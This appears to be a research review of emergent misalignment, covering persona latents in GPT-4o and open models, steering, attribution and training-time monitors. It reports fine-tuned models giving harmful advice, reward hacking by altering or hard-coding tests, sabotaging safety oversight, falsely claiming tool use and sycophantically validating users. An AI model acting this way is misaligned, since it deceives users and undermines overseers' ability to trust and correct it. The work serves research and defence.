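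In chat conversations, latents #89, #31 and #55 are most active when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic. These three and #340, another sarcasm latent, are distinct from one another, with similarities of 0.14 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. People who deliberately write terrible advice online are often joking, so a sarcastic character is a plausible source of such answers. The pattern also appears outside GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes sarcasm, jailbreak and roleplay features becoming more active in four open-weight models.

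### Why would bad advice strengthen a bad character?

Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation starts with pretraining, when a model must learn how different kinds of people write, including villains and trolls, to predict text from the internet. Fine-tuning on bad answers then favours any change that makes those answers more likely. Strengthening a character who would give such answers helps with all 6,000 examples at once, while learning each mistake separately would take many small changes. But the character's other habits then appear when users ask about something else. OpenAI suggests that researchers imagine the kind of person who would do the training task well, then consider what else that person would probably do.

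Dupré la Tour tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with #10 and measuring its loss on each dataset. The loss is lower when the model gives the dataset's answers a higher probability. Steering lowered the loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost every good-advice one, so strengthening the toxic persona does make bad advice easier to fit. The change in loss also predicted fairly well whether a dataset contained good or bad advice, which could help developers check data before training on it.

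However, many different changes would lower the loss, so a change that lowers it isn't necessarily the one that training makes. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism by which fine-tuning activates #10 "unclear".

Similarly, the steering results show that latent #10 can cause misalignment and that the fine-tuned models partly depend on it, but not that fine-tuning works only through this latent. Subtracting its direction removed almost all misalignment from the insecure-code model but much less from the model trained on bad legal advice. Training on bad advice also makes some latents less active, including ones related to helpful answers.

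A broader evaluation with 179 prompts gives a stronger reason to doubt that one latent is responsible. GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona latent, #10, recommended illegal actions in 54% of the relevant tests but made no factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors in 61 to 92% of tests. These models had learned to give wrong information, and steering with the toxic persona latent didn't reproduce that behaviour. Steering with the sarcasm latent, #31, produced factual errors in 22% of tests. None of the ten latents reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

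The results fit a mixture of characters better than a single one. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement latent. Steering with #55 also produced the most absurd answers, and models in which it was more active gave absurd answers more often. But this comparison used only one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents produce behaviour.

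### Can the latents give an early warning?

Among the models the researchers compared, the rise in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned. They had chosen the latent using many of the same models, so this is weaker evidence than it would be on new ones.

With datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The activity of latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer monitoring the latent would have had a reason to inspect the data before any of the 44 prompts revealed a problem.

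The latent also rose in a model that had learned to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that passed tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both models had a misalignment score of 0%, but they did worse than honestly trained versions on two other tests:

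| Model | Confident answers to questions that need unavailable tools | Sabotage of safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest solutions | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, reward hacking | 17.8% | 45.7% |
| o3-mini, honest solutions | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| o3-mini, reward hacking | 27.1% | 32.8% |

#10 was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in the honest version, but less active than in the bad-advice models. This is a useful hint, though #10 doesn't measure deception itself. Steering with it did not increase the deceptive answers about tools, but steering with a different latent, which responds to characters lying to one another, did.

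Low activity in latent #10 does not guarantee good behaviour. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers became incoherent and mildly misaligned even though the latent was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is a separate effect, because it appeared with both good and bad data and almost disappeared when they excluded the more incoherent models.

All these tests started from misbehaviour the researchers already knew about. To see how the method would work without that knowledge, they ranked the latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona ranked 58th, and #31, #55 and #89 ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd respectively. Someone reading through the top 100 could have found all four, but would have needed a test for the misbehaviour to know which latents caused it.

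Wang and colleagues propose building an "early warning system" to detect such changes during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built one for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It uses seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, which they found by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions. Every ten training steps, the monitor estimates the rate of misaligned answers from how far the activations have moved along these directions. On datasets not used to calibrate it, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm by the time misaligned answers passed 6%. It also outperformed a monitor based on SAE features. So early warning from activations looks practical,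 but it may not need an SAE.

### Retraining on good answers

The simplest remedy didn't need an SAE either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 4.1% after 40 examples and to 0.1% after 120, when only a single ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 training steps.

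However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. Unrelated good data may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour, leaving more of what the model learned from the insecure code. On the wider evaluation, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps of retraining.

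The researchers also began with the mildest of their nine cases, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how many examples a model with a score of 60% would need. They caution that so little retraining may not reverse other types of misalignment, and advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training.

### An easy case for an audit

The project made Wang and colleagues more optimistic about SAEs. They immediately got hypotheses to test from the latents, and they made progress faster than with simpler ways of finding directions in a model's activations. The disappointing probing studies had not ruled out this kind of use.

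Dupré la Tour and Mossing explain why emergent misalignment was a relatively easy problem to investigate. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it reliably, and could use a grader to detect it. The fine-tuning was short, so the model's internal representations stayed similar enough for the same SAE to work before and after. And because the training data was so narrow, the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most. An ordinary round of post-training teaches a model many things at once, so they expect that ranking latents by their change in activity would find even fewer of the ones that cause a given behaviour.

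## Has the persona explanation held up in later work?

Later work has supported part of the persona explanation. Researchers have found latents for villains, jailbreaks and sarcasm in several open models, and steering with them can cause or reduce emergent misalignment. There is less support for the idea that training on bad data activates a single evil character, since models trained on different bad data differ in both their misbehavior and their internal changes. Dupré la Tour's two posts of December 2025 also revised the explanation to include a role for the model's normal assistant character, and introduced a better way to look for causes.

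### The assistant persona latent

The persona paper had focused on latents that became more active after training on bad advice. In his solo post for OpenAI, Dupré la Tour studied the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. He added each latent's direction to the misaligned models to see whether this would improve their behaviour. Of the ten latents that improved it most, seven activate on advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text, which one might expect from a helpful assistant. Another activates on sad news, which is harder to explain.

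Latent #-1 fell the most in activity and had the strongest effect. Adding it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other latents that re-aligned the models made them less coherent.

Dupré la Tour calls #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. In web text, it activates on instructional writing that reminds him of ChatGPT's default tone. In chats, it is the most active latent on the marker that opens each assistant message. GPT-5 compared steered answers and described those with the latent added as clear and practical, and those with it subtracted as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

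Many of the latents that were best at re-aligning the misaligned models did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when Dupré la Tour subtracted them, whereas the toxic persona latent and related latents could both misalign GPT-4o and re-align the misaligned models. He therefore describes the toxic latents as "active drivers" of misalignment and the assistant latents as "protective". On this view, weakening the assistant persona allows another persona to appear but doesn't determine which one. However, the steering results don't show how much the loss of latent #-1 contributes to misalignment, because a strong push towards ordinary assistant behaviour might fix a model whatever had gone wrong with it.

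*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) gives some indirect support to his speculation that any new persona comes at the default one's expense. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' activations. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. According to Anthropic's summary, pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. Characters far from that end sometimes complied with harmful requests. Keeping activations within their normal range along this axis roughly halved harmful responses to persona jailbreaks, without hurting performance on capability tests.

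This is close to the asymmetry Dupré la Tour found, and the researchers found it without using an SAE. But they changed the models' characters with prompts and steering, while his speculation is about training. They also didn't test models fine-tuned on bad advice.

### Looking for causes instead of changes

Model diffing requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't, and it can miss causes whose activity changes little between them. In the second post, Dupré la Tour and Mossing instead ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

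The ideal test would be to set a latent to its average level and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. With 2 million latents, this would take 2 million runs of the model for each answer. Attribution approximates all of these results from a single gradient calculation:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The second bracket is therefore how far the activations are above their average in that direction. The gradient g describes how the loss changes with the activations. If g · d is negative, moving the activations along d lowers the loss, which makes the answer more likely.

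Suppose g · d is −0.2 for a misaligned answer, and the activations are 2.5 above their average along d. Then δ = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so returning the latent to its average level would raise the loss by about 0.5. For an aligned answer to the same prompt, g · d might be +0.1, giving δ = −0.25. The latent's score for this pair of answers is the difference, 0.75. A latent at its average level scores zero however steep the gradient is, because it was not active enough to have contributed.

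Dupré la Tour and Mossing average these scores over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, which reduces the influence of anything unrelated to the behaviour. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the latent's actual and average levels, so they still check the best candidates by steering.

Their first case study used a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, and 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They collected 148 pairs for the second, whose model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case they steered with the 100 highest-scoring latents. Compared with the 100 latents that had changed most, more of these could cause or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

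In both studies, the same latent had the largest effect of any they tested. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation of users' beliefs by 40%. Dupré la Tour and Mossing don't specify whether these are percentage points, but the first figure must be, because the model they steered showed no misaligned behaviour beforehand. The second probably is too.

They call it the "provocative" latent, because it responds to heated political argument and makes a model's answers aggressive and extreme. It doesn't fit the persona explanation well, since it looks more like a tone than a character. It's also strange that the same tone makes one model malicious and another too agreeable. Perhaps both behaviours involve going to extremes, but the researchers say only that the overlap deserves more attention.

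### Similar latents in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, reported a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started before learning of OpenAI's work, so they arrived at much of the approach independently. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and used SAEs with about 131,000 latents to find what changed. In Llama, one of the latents that fine-tuning strengthened responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and another to manipulative relationships. In Qwen, they found latents for sarcasm and for fictional villains such as Sauron.

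Switching off ten such latents in a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers in each model, though not to zero. The latents were also fairly stable across training runs. Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, and in every run all ten Llama latents were among the 200 that changed most. For Qwen, five of the ten were among the top 200 in all three runs, and nine were in at least two.

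However, many of the bad latents in Llama also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. Arditi and Chen suggested, with very little confidence, that chat models normally suppress these latents and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens that suppression. One of Betley's co-authors replied that narrow fine-tuning may degrade a model generally, including its representation of what an assistant is supposed to do.

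Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues went further in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared each with a version trained on good advice in the same area. They then read descriptions of the latents that had changed most, and steered the well-behaved models with about 30 promising ones per model:

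| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62% came from a latent that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. To check that steering doesn't just break models, Vetter and colleagues also steered every model except Gemma 3 with 50 latents picked at random from those that had changed most. At their most effective strengths, these produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average. The chosen latents averaged only 2 to 5%, so a latent with a sinister description is more likely to cause misalignment but may have no effect.

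The size of a latent's change did not predict how well it could steer any of the models. Attribution was meant to solve this problem. Restoring protective latents did reduce misalignment. One related to the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. But unlike #-1 in GPT-4o, the restored latents did not make the models more coherent.

If models learn evil characters from pretraining text, fine-tuning on more of that text might be enough to bring the characters out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and found texts featuring villains, domination and cynical commentary. They paired the most promising documents with suitable prompts and fine-tuned three models on them. Misalignment never rose above 4.6%, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini instead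 wrote new prompts and answers inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 fine-tuned on them reached 10.4% misalignment, compared with 4.0% when GPT-4o mini worked from random documents.

The villainous content therefore has some effect, but apparently only when it appears as an assistant's answer or in a language model's phrasing. The experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities. The first would fit the persona explanation, because a villain in a story isn't evidence about the assistant's character.

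### One character or several?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found signs of a shared mechanism without using an SAE. They computed a "misalignment direction" for each of several models from differences in average activations. The directions were nearly the same even when the models were trained on different kinds of bad advice, with similarities mostly above 0.8.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions were similar because the datasets were alike. In their tests on the open model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate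 to 15.3%. These results are strong evidence against one universal direction, but weaker evidence against the persona paper's account, in which different datasets strengthen different mixtures of latents.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They found that the fine-tuned models' answers were most evil on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73. When they instead instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, but it ranged from +0.69 for Gemma to −0.66 for Olmo. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced about the same pattern as fine-tuning.

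These results are evidence against a complete change of character. They fit better with a character that some prompts bring out more than others. Even the persona paper's models did not misbehave every time.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the dataset also affects whether a model identifies itself as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

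A deceptive villain might claim to be good, so this doesn't rule out a persona. But when asked which of two answers they were more likely to give, models in the second group also tended to reject their own harmful answers. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A single malicious character with a consistent view of itself can't explain both groups.

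There is still some evidence that different misaligned models share internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three harmful fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tune.

### Does training need the persona?

The steering experiments left open whether fine-tuning works through the persona latents. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any bad training, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in activations had to come from it. Nadaf extracted a few directions that captured this difference in each of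 four unrelated areas, and found that the directions from different areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This supports two important parts of the persona explanation, that the relevant structure exists before the bad training and that the training depends on it.

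But the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already learned to be an assistant, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) got a similar result with a milder intervention in *BLOCK-EM*. They discouraged models from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six areas. According to Nadaf, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the training data. The blocked features therefore seem to be the easiest route to misalignment, but not the only one.

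Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why training on bad advice might strengthen toxic latents even if the model infers nothing about character. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by 1 along the first also moves them by 0.3 along the second. In Vetter and colleagues' summary of the argument, training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones. This could be compatible with the persona explanation, since two features might lie close together because the same kinds of people display both.

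Nadaf's experiments also raise doubts about how reliably the original effect appears. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code framed as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Betley's group had found more misalignment in the models trained on insecure code without the educational framing, which is one of the main reasons to think implied intent matters. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models.

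### A changed character or a damaged one?

Bad training might also make a model worse at playing characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models to answer 30 moral questions on a six-point scale while playing each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's characters made cruder judgements, choosing one of the two extremes 73% of the time, up from 19% originally. After training on secure code, the figure was 48%.

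The fine-tuned models also gave less consistent answers when Costa and Vicente repeated a question. A measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. In the ICML 2026 abstract of an earlier version, Costa and Vicente had presented these effects as specific to training that causes emergent misalignment. The newer figures suggest that most of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

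They also found that Qwen3-235B's activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The effect was clear only near the final layers. Shifting every character by the same amount towards a darker one would not produce this result, so something else must have changed as well.

Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona latent might reflect a model failing to maintain any coherent character, rather than adopting a dark one. The evidence from GPT-4o makes this less likely, since persona jailbreaks activate the latent and steering with it produces a coherent villain. But Costa and Vicente don't treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive, and a partial collapse could help explain Arditi and Chen's puzzle. If any narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's assistant character, bad latents could become somewhat more active even after training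 on good advice.
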